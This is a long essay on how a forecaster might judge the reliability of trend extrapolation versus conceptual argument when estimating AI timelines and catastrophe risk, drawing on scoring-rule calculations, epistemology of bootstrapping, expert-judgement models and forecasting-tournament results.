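One way to estimate a risk is by induction from similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

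A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a model, as scientists do for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model for AI. Estimates that start from the brain's computing power rest on much shakier assumptions and have no bearing on loss of control.

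That leaves subjective judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published graph. Their written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a good forecasting record would help, since we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

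These are strong objections to treating an extinction estimate as a measurement, but they don't rule out ranking, and Narayanan and Kapoor do some themselves. They accept that skill at predicting well-defined AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will predict later ones. For example, they agree with forecasters on the site Metaculus who gave a 96% chance of human-machine "intelligence parity" before 2040, but only because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Their essay therefore gives the forecaster a reason to trust a well-defined timeline more than a conditional credence in catastrophe.

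Their standard is also stricter than hers. They ask what could justify a government in restricting people's freedom, and they don't object to private use of the same forecasts. She only wants her credences to fit together and be as accurate as possible, so she doesn't have to persuade every reasonable citizen.

A person checking her own processes also has to look for errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as the tendency of people who worry about AI to join the field. They set aside reasons for underestimates, partly because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be fair in a policy debate, but a person who examined her own processes this way would tend to confirm what she already suspected. A reader commented below their essay that the uncertainty also applies to their claim that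 restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

### How many forecasts would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%. They say it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

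The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F and G differ only when p is below ε, and on such a question F's expected advantage is

logarithmic: p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))
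Brier: (ε − p)².

Adding these up over all values of p from 0 to ε gives F's average advantage per question, d. It is about ε²/4, or 0.000025, on the logarithmic score and ε³/3, or 0.00000033, on the Brier score.

Luck easily hides an advantage this small. Even a perfect forecaster's score varies from one question to the next, with a variance s² of 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. (A footnote in the essay gives about 0.1 for both.) In the thought experiment, F and G answer different sets of questions, so each has separate luck. If each answers N questions, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2s²/N. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, d must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that difference, so

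N = 1.645² × 2s²/d².

This gives about 2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 2 trillion for the Brier score. The essay leaves out the constants, so its figures are 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion). The first is too low by a factor of about twenty, and the second is about right.

Both numbers become far smaller if F and G answer the same questions. Their scores are then identical whenever p is at least 1%, so luck on those questions cancels out. What matters is the variance of the difference between their two scores on a single question, which is about ε²/4 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score. The required numbers are

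logarithmic: N = 1.645² × (ε²/4)/(ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² = 108,000
Brier: N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3)/(ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² = 81,000.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor | Different questions, with constants | Same questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic score | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier score | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

The last column is approximate because a sample this size contains too few of the rare events for the bell curve to fit well. A more exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000.

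Nearly all of those questions are wasted, because only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. Among the forecasts where G said exactly 1%, the events happen about half as often as G claims, and around a thousand such forecasts would probably be enough to notice this. So G's habit isn't, as the essay puts it, "simply empirically undetectable". A thousand is still a lot, but competitions that score many people on the same questions could collect that many by asking about rare events.

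The forecaster would need much less data to resolve her own conflict. Suppose she had fifty independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.05, and one process gave 0.05 every time while another gave 0.20. The first would have the better logarithmic score about 96% of the time. But she doesn't have fifty questions that resemble AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about similar cases is a much bigger problem for her than their calculation.

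An employee of Metaculus answered the essay by arguing that people can usefully put probabilities on events without clear precedent. Forecasters on the site gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021 and a 70% chance by 11 February 2022. Around both dates, news outlets published predictions that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The employee also suggested keeping track of who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI. Such tracking is a good answer to the claim that we can't tell forecasters apart, but being right about the pace of AI supports a person's timeline more than her credence in catastrophe.

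The employee's best argument may be one of their own examples, which contains a mistake. In it, someone gives extinction from AI a one-in-a-million chance and a hugely disruptive cyberattack carried out with AI a 1% chance, and would raise the first figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those credences are incoherent, because the chance of extinction given the attack can't be more than 0.000001/0.01, or one in ten thousand. If the person had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that an attack would be worrying, nobody could have found the conflict.

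### When circular support is good enough

Alston thought an epistemically circular argument could still justify its conclusion. On his view, a person who sees a tree and has no reason to doubt her eyes is justified in believing that there is a tree, even if she has never considered whether perception is reliable. She can therefore be justified in believing the premises of a track-record argument before she is justified in believing its conclusion, so the argument can add support. If she always had to justify the reliability of a source first, she would also have to justify the reliability of whatever she used to do that, and so on without end.

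The defence works only if the source is reliable. Alston later pointed out, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that crystal-ball gazing can be defended the same way. If it is reliable, its own record can show that it is. So the defence doesn't help anyone separate good sources from bad ones. Alston had also said from the start that such an argument can't rationally convince anyone who doubts the source.

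Michael Bergmann also defends some circular support, but Lynch and Silva report that he thinks a circular argument can justify its conclusion only for someone who isn't questioning the source and has no reason to. The forecaster has reason to question each of her three processes, because her credences conflict and she knows that at least one process has gone wrong. She therefore can't clear any process with a record that depends on that process's own output.

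Others have tried to say where bootstrapping fails. Briesen describes Jonathan Weisberg's No-Feedback constraint, which Roxanne violates at her last step, the induction. This seems the right place to look for the failure, because her only data are the readings, which don't show whether they were right. She inferred the matches from those readings and then used them in the induction as if she had observed them separately. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg rejects too much. They argue that relatively modest restrictions, based on older work in the philosophy of science, are enough to block Roxanne's inference without banning this kind of reasoning altogether.

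### Comparing two sources with a third

The sceptical argument is strongest against someone who doubts every source at once. In Melchior's version, a person can check one thermometer against a second, but if she wants to show that both are reliable and has only their readings, she is bootstrapping again. A third thermometer wouldn't help, because she would have to show that it is reliable too.

But people rarely need to certify everything they use. If two thermometers read 20 and 26 degrees, a third that reads 21 is good evidence against the second, as long as it isn't likely to be off by five degrees and doesn't share a fault with the first. The third could be less accurate than the better of the first two and still show which of them is better. If someone has a reason to doubt the third, they can check it too, but merely being able to doubt it isn't a reason.

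Like anyone who uses a dipstick, the forecaster can't prove without circularity that her memory, her arithmetic and her ability to read a published forecast are reliable. But the conflict between her credences gives her no reason to doubt these abilities, so she can use them to compare trend extrapolation with conceptual argument.

She will have trouble finding a third source that is separate enough from the other two. Her overall judgement is a poor candidate because it produced one of the conflicting credences, and she probably considered trends and arguments in forming it.

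### A test for evidence of reliability

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains what is wrong with Roxanne's method by appealing to the old idea that an investigation can't support a claim if it had no chance of undermining it. In his example, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The jester is a ladies' man, and every story he tells is true, but the king learns nothing about the rumour because he would have heard much the same stories either way.

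For credences, the idea follows from the rules of probability. Let R be the claim that a process is reliable, and suppose the process faces a check that it can pass or fail. Then

P(R) = P(pass) × P(R given pass) + P(fail) × P(R given fail).

P(R) is the average of P(R given pass) and P(R given fail), weighted by the probability of each result. If the process has some chance of failing and P(R given fail) is at least P(R), then P(R given pass) is at most P(R). If the process is certain to pass, P(R given pass) equals P(R).

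Suppose the forecaster starts with a credence of 0.5 that a process is reliable. She thinks a reliable process would pass a certain check 90% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. A pass raises her credence to 0.45/0.65, or 0.69, and a failure lowers it to 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. If an unreliable process would also pass 90% of the time, she should stay at 0.5 whether the process passes or fails.

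Evidence that a process is reliable should therefore come from a check that meets two conditions. First, the process could have failed the check, and would have been more likely to fail if it were unreliable. Second, the check doesn't assume that the process's own output is true. Roxanne's record meets neither condition.

The second condition allows some checks that use only a process's own output. If a gauge reads full and then empty a minute later in a parked car, Roxanne can conclude that something is wrong without assuming that either reading was right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman made a similar point that randomly unreliable eyesight would produce many contradictory beliefs. But a gauge that always reads a quarter too high would pass this check, and so could someone who always overestimates risk by the same factor.

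A check can also depend only partly on the process's own output. Suppose there is an even chance that the check in the numerical example only repeats that output, in which case the process is certain to pass. A reliable process would then pass 95% of the time and an unreliable one 70% of the time, so a pass would raise the forecaster's credence that the process is reliable only to 0.58. When two experts agree about AI after reading the same essays, their agreement may be a partly dependent check of this kind.

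A match between the forecaster's conceptual argument and her p(doom) doesn't meet the conditions if she adjusted one to fit the other. An argument that explains away every possible observation doesn't meet them either, and AgentMa accuses some arguments for AI risk of doing this. A dated forecast of a measurable quantity meets both conditions if she writes it down in advance and someone else scores it. But it tests the process only on that quantity, and she still has to judge how relevant the result is to catastrophe.

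## Ranking processes by task and by settled questions

The forecaster can't yet score trend extrapolation on human-level AI by 2040, or conceptual argument on catastrophe, but she may be able to judge their reliability in two other ways. She can ask what kind of task each process has to do, since psychologists have studied which tasks experts do well. She can also look for similar questions that already have answers. Neither approach assumes that a process's output is correct, so both can supply the non-circular evidence she needs. But both require an assumption about how far reliability on one task or question carries over to another.

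### Shanteau's conditions for good judgement

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed conditions under which experts do well or badly. Armstrong and colleagues, who reproduce his list, report that expert performance depends mainly on the nature of the task. Performance drops sharply when experts find out late, or never, whether they were right.

The table applies Shanteau's ten conditions to the forecaster's timeline and to her conditional credence. It also includes a forecast of next year's benchmark score, because trend extrapolation has a track record on such forecasts.

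| Experts do better when | Next year's benchmark score | Human-level AI by 2040 | Catastrophe given human-level AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what they judge stays the same | Partly | No | No |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Yes | Partly | No |
| they agree on what they are judging | Yes | No | No |
| the problem is fairly predictable | Partly | No | No |
| people expect some errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
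| the task repeats | Yes | No | No |
| they get feedback | Yes | No | No |
| objective analysis is possible | Yes | Partly | No |
| they can split the problem into parts | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| decision aids are common | Yes | Partly | No |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Anyone can fit a curve for 2040 objectively, but there is no objective way to choose the point on it that counts as human-level. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe into six steps, but the steps depend on each other. Armstrong and colleagues applied the list to AI timelines and found only one clearly favourable condition, which is that people expect and allow errors.

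Trend extrapolation meets most of the conditions when it forecasts next year's score, but few when it forecasts 2040. It still does better than conceptual argument on three of them, because it deals partly with things rather than behaviour, allows some objective analysis and has some decision aids. That is a reason to give the conditional credence a larger standard error than the timeline, but the list isn't enough to determine how much larger. The forecaster originally made it five times larger (1.0 against 0.2).

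To use the list this way, she has to assume that the conditions that mattered in the fields psychologists studied also matter for AI forecasts. This assumption is plausible for someone who names a date from experience. It is less clear for a fitted curve, which doesn't learn from feedback, although the person who chooses the data and the threshold can. Armstrong and colleagues note that experts who predict badly can often design a simple model that predicts better than they do, and they think the best AI predictions probably come from models that split the problem into parts. That supports trend models, but also conceptual arguments written out in steps.

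Two of the ten conditions, repetition and feedback, directly favor forecasts that settle soon. I think forecasts based on trends deserve some credit for this, because people who discover their errors can correct them. But someone who gets twenty rounds of feedback on one-year forecasts learns how to forecast next year's score without learning whether a high score amounts to human-level AI.

### Grades for methods of estimating catastrophe

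Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and graded current and potential methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles what nobody knows. Accessibility is how easily a small research group can apply it, and utility is how much its results help people communicate and set policy.

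| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
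| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The analytical arguments here are mostly versions of the doomsday argument, which uses our present position in human history to estimate how long humanity will last. The forecaster's conceptual argument is closer to individual opinion than to these. In the review, every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion.

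Only two of the criteria, rigour and uncertainty, bear on reliability, and the forecaster's processes score about equally on them. Extrapolation gets a slightly worse grade than individual opinion for rigour and a slightly better one for uncertainty. These grades fit her case only loosely, because most of the extrapolations in the review estimate how often events such as asteroid impacts happen, whereas she extends a growth curve.

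Starting from data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two research teams that used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would cause a pandemic. The teams' probabilities differed by a factor of more than ten million. Carlsmith and Lifland worked through the same conceptual argument, and their estimates differed by a factor of six.

Setting out a conceptual argument well can earn it a better grade. A fault tree is a diagram of the failures that would combine to cause a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues' four barriers amount to a small fault tree, and the dependence between barriers that Grossi pointed out is a known weakness of such diagrams. A Bayesian network accounts for this dependence by specifying how the probability of each event depends on the others. But when evidence is scarce, its results depend heavily on the probabilities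 the modeller starts with, so the forecaster couldn't learn from a better diagram whether alignment has a 50% or a 75% chance of holding.

Beard and colleagues call their assessment informal, and they did not grade methods on past accuracy. A forecaster who reads the grades as a ranking of reliability has to assume that methods that handle evidence and uncertainty well also give estimates closer to the truth. This assumption is reasonable, but nobody can check it for existential hazards. At least methods get no credit in these grades for producing questions that settle soon, and without that credit extrapolation does not clearly rank above the other methods.

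### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

People have previously misjudged which AI predictions to trust. In 1955, four researchers proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth on how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months.

They seemed well placed to know. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester had designed one of IBM's first mass-produced computers. The other two, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had also worked on the theory of thinking machines. Armstrong and colleagues found the four researchers' proposal careful and well organised. The four had split the problem into parts, suggested simple models for some of them and acknowledged known difficulties, such as the inefficiency of searching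 through every possibility.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field ten years later in a paper titled "Alchemy and AI". He had no background in AI and ridiculed the people who did. He argued that computers would struggle with context and ambiguous language, and that early successes in AI kept leading to grand claims and then disappointment.

The Dartmouth group did better on most of Shanteau's conditions that apply. Its members had built things and seen whether they worked, they had mathematical tools, and they had divided up the problem. Dreyfus relied mainly on his own judgement. Armstrong and colleagues think people in 1965 would have been justified in finding his view somewhat implausible, but it held up better for decades. The problems were much harder than the Dartmouth group expected, often for the reasons Dreyfus gave.

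Dreyfus was wrong about the long run, though. He suggested that digital computers might be close to their limits and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent ones. By 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could cite programs that beat every human at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and language models now routinely handle ambiguous sentences. Dreyfus judged the timing better than the Dartmouth group, which was wrong by decades, but the group's conjecture that machines could simulate the features of intelligence has held up better than his suggestion about limits.

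The Dartmouth group had no data series to extend, and Dreyfus relied partly on a pattern he saw in the history of the field, so the case doesn't compare reasoning from trends with reasoning from concepts. It does give us a reason not to rank processes by credentials and careful presentation.

One case shouldn't change the forecaster's mind very much. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that such outward signs pick the better predictor 80% of the time or only 50% of the time. If she chose a case at random and the signs failed, her credence in the 80% figure would fall from 0.5 to

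(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29.

She should move less than that, because the Dartmouth and Dreyfus cases are famous partly because they were surprising. Armstrong and colleagues think computer scientists in 1965 should have accepted that Dreyfus might be right and watched to see whether the pattern he described continued. They don't recommend siding with outsiders, who are usually wrong.

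### Cooke's classical model

Settled questions can give the forecaster a more direct test. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed for risk analysis, weights experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities under study and for calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will learn.

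The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. An expert's percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fall in each range, p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The statistical accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. It is calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here is an invented example with ten questions.

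| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Statistical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.0001 |

An expert's informativeness score is higher when their ranges are narrower. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that doubling the score corresponds to roughly halving the width of the expert's 90% range. The model multiplies informativeness by statistical accuracy to get a weight, and it drops experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. If B is twice as informative as A, the product is 0.55 for A and 0.20 for B, so A gets 73% of the weight and B gets 27%. C would get almost no weight even with ranges a quarter as wide as A's.

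Large differences like this are common. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

Researchers can seldom test the weights on the questions a study was about, because the answers rarely become known. Instead, Cooke and colleagues split the calibration questions, using 80% to set the weights and the rest to test them. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45. Across 49 studies with 530 experts, performance weights beat equal weights in 42. If the weighting made no difference, the chance of 42 or more would be about one in 5.5 million.

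The gain came from narrower ranges, which made the combined forecasts much more informative. Average statistical accuracy was a little lower with performance weights, at 0.43 against 0.54. The gain was largest in studies where the model gave all the weight to the best expert.

Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Robert Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. These tests removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Colson and Cooke object that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question an expert got badly wrong increases that expert's weight in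 predicting its answer. The objection is sound, though much of the favourable evidence comes from the model's inventor and his collaborators.

To test whether the differences between experts were due to luck, Cooke and colleagues also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. Performance varied far more between experts in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so someone who does well on some questions in a field tends to do well on others in that field.

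Using the model means assuming that this skill also extends to unsettled questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, which applies the model to drug resistance, therefore describes calibration questions as "closely related to the variables of interest". Beard and colleagues doubt that anyone can meet this requirement for existential risk. People who successfully predict AI milestones a year ahead might also be good at predicting the long-term future of AI, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to find out how the two abilities are related.

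Another problem is that the forecaster's processes, unlike Cooke's experts, can't all be tested on the same questions. Trend extrapolation can predict next year's benchmark scores, but a conceptual argument about what goals imply can't. If she scored her processes only on benchmarks, conceptual argument would get no weight because it had produced no predictions, and she might mistake that for evidence that it had predicted badly.

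### Near-term accuracy and AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was held partly to find out whether people who forecast the short term accurately tend to hold a particular view of long-term risk. Its 169 participants answered questions between June and October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The settled questions covered AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

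The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

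Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
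| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Rapid progress in language models would raise all four results, so the four outcomes are closer to a single test than to four independent ones. On that test, the experts did better than the superforecasters by a factor of two to four. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did.

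The experts' advantage may also reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields, experts predicted more progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

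Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose estimates of long-term risk are most credible. That seems right, but the test could easily have missed a weak relationship, such as a true correlation of 0.15 in either direction, because the standard error would be about 0.08 even if all 169 participants were included. With only 38 questions, luck also affects accuracy scores, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero.

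Using the tournament to rank views about 2100 assumes that skill carries over from questions that settle within three years. But Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters' success falls significantly when they predict more than a year ahead, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that skill in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another.

The tournament also compared people with two simple formulas, which is more useful for ranking processes. One extended the current trend and the other predicted no change. Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

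This is the best evidence so far for trend extrapolation as a process. But the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change formula would also imply that human-level AI never arrives, and its success over three years is not a good reason to use it for 2040. The forecaster needs some other reason to expect the trend formula to be more accurate through 2040, such as the long history of steady growth in computing.

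Suppose the near-term results make her 90% confident that trend extrapolation is the more reliable of her two processes on questions that settle within three years. She thinks there is a 30% chance that this ranking carries over to her own questions, and she would otherwise be undecided. Her confidence that trend extrapolation is more reliable there should be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62.

More near-term questions could raise the 0.9 but not the 0.3, so even certainty about the near-term ranking would take her only to 0.65.

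### Settled questions for conceptual arguments

With a longer record, we can better estimate a process's reliability, but that reliability isn't necessarily higher. Suppose one process has been right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, another on 7 of 10, and a third has no settled questions yet. Laplace's rule puts their chances of being right next time at 0.70, 0.67 and 0.50. The last figure comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption. If the forecaster had other grounds for expecting the untested process to be right 80% of the time, that process would rank first.

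Proposals for more forecasting could make this imbalance worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate track records for superforecasters, machine learning researchers and prediction markets. That would help people judge timelines, though according to the report, extending such methods to long-range questions is an open problem. Unless some of the milestones concern how AI systems behave and how people respond, conceptual arguments about catastrophe would still have almost no track record.

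People can instead choose questions for their relevance. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs about the risk. Predictions based on a conceptual argument can turn out wrong on questions like these, so the answers could give the argument a track record.

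Near misses are another source of relevant questions. Beard and colleagues suggest prediction markets on events such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance of no impact in a century, so someone who looked only at impacts would probably underestimate the danger. Close passes give a better estimate because they happen more often and physics connects them to impacts. For AI, a serious loss of control that people reversed would be a near miss, but researchers have no comparable theory of how often a loss of control would become permanent.

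The next group of tournament questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of timelines by a factor of nine, whereas if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91). Either result would mostly be evidence about timelines and would barely test the forecaster's 0.25 for catastrophe given human-level AI.

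## Ranking processes without settled answers

The forecaster may be able to learn something about her processes before 2030. An unreliable process tends to disagree with independent sources, contradict itself, or produce a new number without new evidence. It may also depend on a pattern that arose by chance. She can check for these signs now without assuming that any process's output is true.

### Working out accuracy from agreement

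Suppose three people answer the same long list of yes-or-no questions, and nobody has the answer key. If their errors are independent, we can work out each person's accuracy from how often they agree.

Dawid and Skene pioneered this approach in 1979. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual procedure. An analyst guesses the answers, often by majority vote, and uses the guesses to estimate each person's accuracy. The analyst then gives the more accurate people more weight, guesses again, and repeats until the results stop changing. The final result can be inaccurate if the first guesses are poor.

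*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids the guessing by solving for three sources at a time. Each yes counts as +1 and each no as −1. If y is the correct answer and x is a source's answer, then a is the average of x times y over all the questions. A source that is always right has a = 1, one that guesses at random has a = 0, and in general a source's accuracy is (1 + a)/2.

Nobody knows y, but y² is always 1, so y drops out when we multiply two people's answers together. If A and B err independently, and their errors are as common on yes-questions as on no-questions, then

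average of x_A x_B = average of (x_A y)(x_B y) = a_A × a_B.

The left side needs no answer key. Here is an example.

| Pair | How often they agree | Mean product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives

a_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So a_A is 0.8, and the same method gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The accuracies of A, B and C are 90%, 80% and 70%. Two people wouldn't be enough to work out these values, because a product of 0.48 could come from 0.8 and 0.6 or from 0.96 and 0.5.

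The list does have to be long. With 100 questions, luck would typically shift these estimates by six to eight percentage points, almost as much as the gaps between the three people. With 1,000 questions, the typical error is about two points. With an answer key, 100 questions would be enough to estimate A's accuracy to within about three points.

The method works well in favourable conditions. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent sources, some of them worse than chance, answering 600 questions, and their version identified the most accurate source at least 80% of the time. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) proves that an analyst can recover the sources' accuracies, not only their order, if their errors are independent.

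This test can meet the standard for non-circular evidence, because the three people might have agreed no more often than chance, and the calculation doesn't require assuming that any of them is right. But the analyst has to know from some other source that they are right more often than chance, since A, B and C would agree exactly as often as in the table if they were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

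Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.20 in a claim hears three independent sources report it. Each source had a probability p of reporting the claim if it was true and q if it was false. If q is half of p, her credence should rise to 0.67. If q equals p, the sources are guessing, and her credence should stay at 0.20. If q is twice p, it should fall to 0.03. If she knows only that the sources are better than guessing, and treats every value of q/p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it should rise to 0.65. Most of the increase therefore comes from believing that the sources are better than guessing, which their agreement on a single claim can't establish.

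### Agreement about AI catastrophe

The forecaster can't use this method on catastrophe given human-level AI, because the method needs a long list of questions and this is only one. If three people all answered no, every product would be 1, and the method would rate each of them 100% accurate.

She could lengthen the list with other unsettled questions about AI, but the people who answer them probably don't err independently, because many have read the same essays and talked to each other. Suppose B and C in the example share enough errors to agree 80% of the time instead of 62%, with no change in either's accuracy. Their mean product rises to 0.60, and the method produces these estimates.

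| | True accuracy | Estimate if B and C share errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 82% |

A is the most accurate but now ranks last, because B and C share errors that A doesn't make. A forecaster who applied the method to a community that often discusses AI risk could easily underrate an outsider who was right.

Parisi and colleagues show that large groups of sources can sometimes overcome this problem. In another simulation, a third of the sources followed a shared target instead of the truth, and the method still found the best source at least 80% of the time. Such a group leaves a recognisable pattern in the data, but finding it takes many sources and many questions. Independent sources are also hard to find. When Parisi and colleagues tested 33 learning algorithms on 17 real datasets, many made identical errors on some of the datasets.

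Rare events cause a further difficulty. Two people who answer no to every question about catastrophes will agree every time, even if neither knows anything. Parisi and colleagues therefore measure how far the answers vary together. For independent sources, this equals a term that depends on their accuracies, multiplied by 1 − b², where b is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes minus the share whose correct answer is no. If the correct answer is yes for one question in twenty, b is −0.9 and 1 − b² is 0.19, so the signal is less than a fifth as strong as on a list split evenly between yes and no.

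### Coherence as a sign of accuracy

Researchers can also check a person's answers against each other. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked people for extra, logically related probabilities, adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, and gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. In two studies, the resulting group estimates improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

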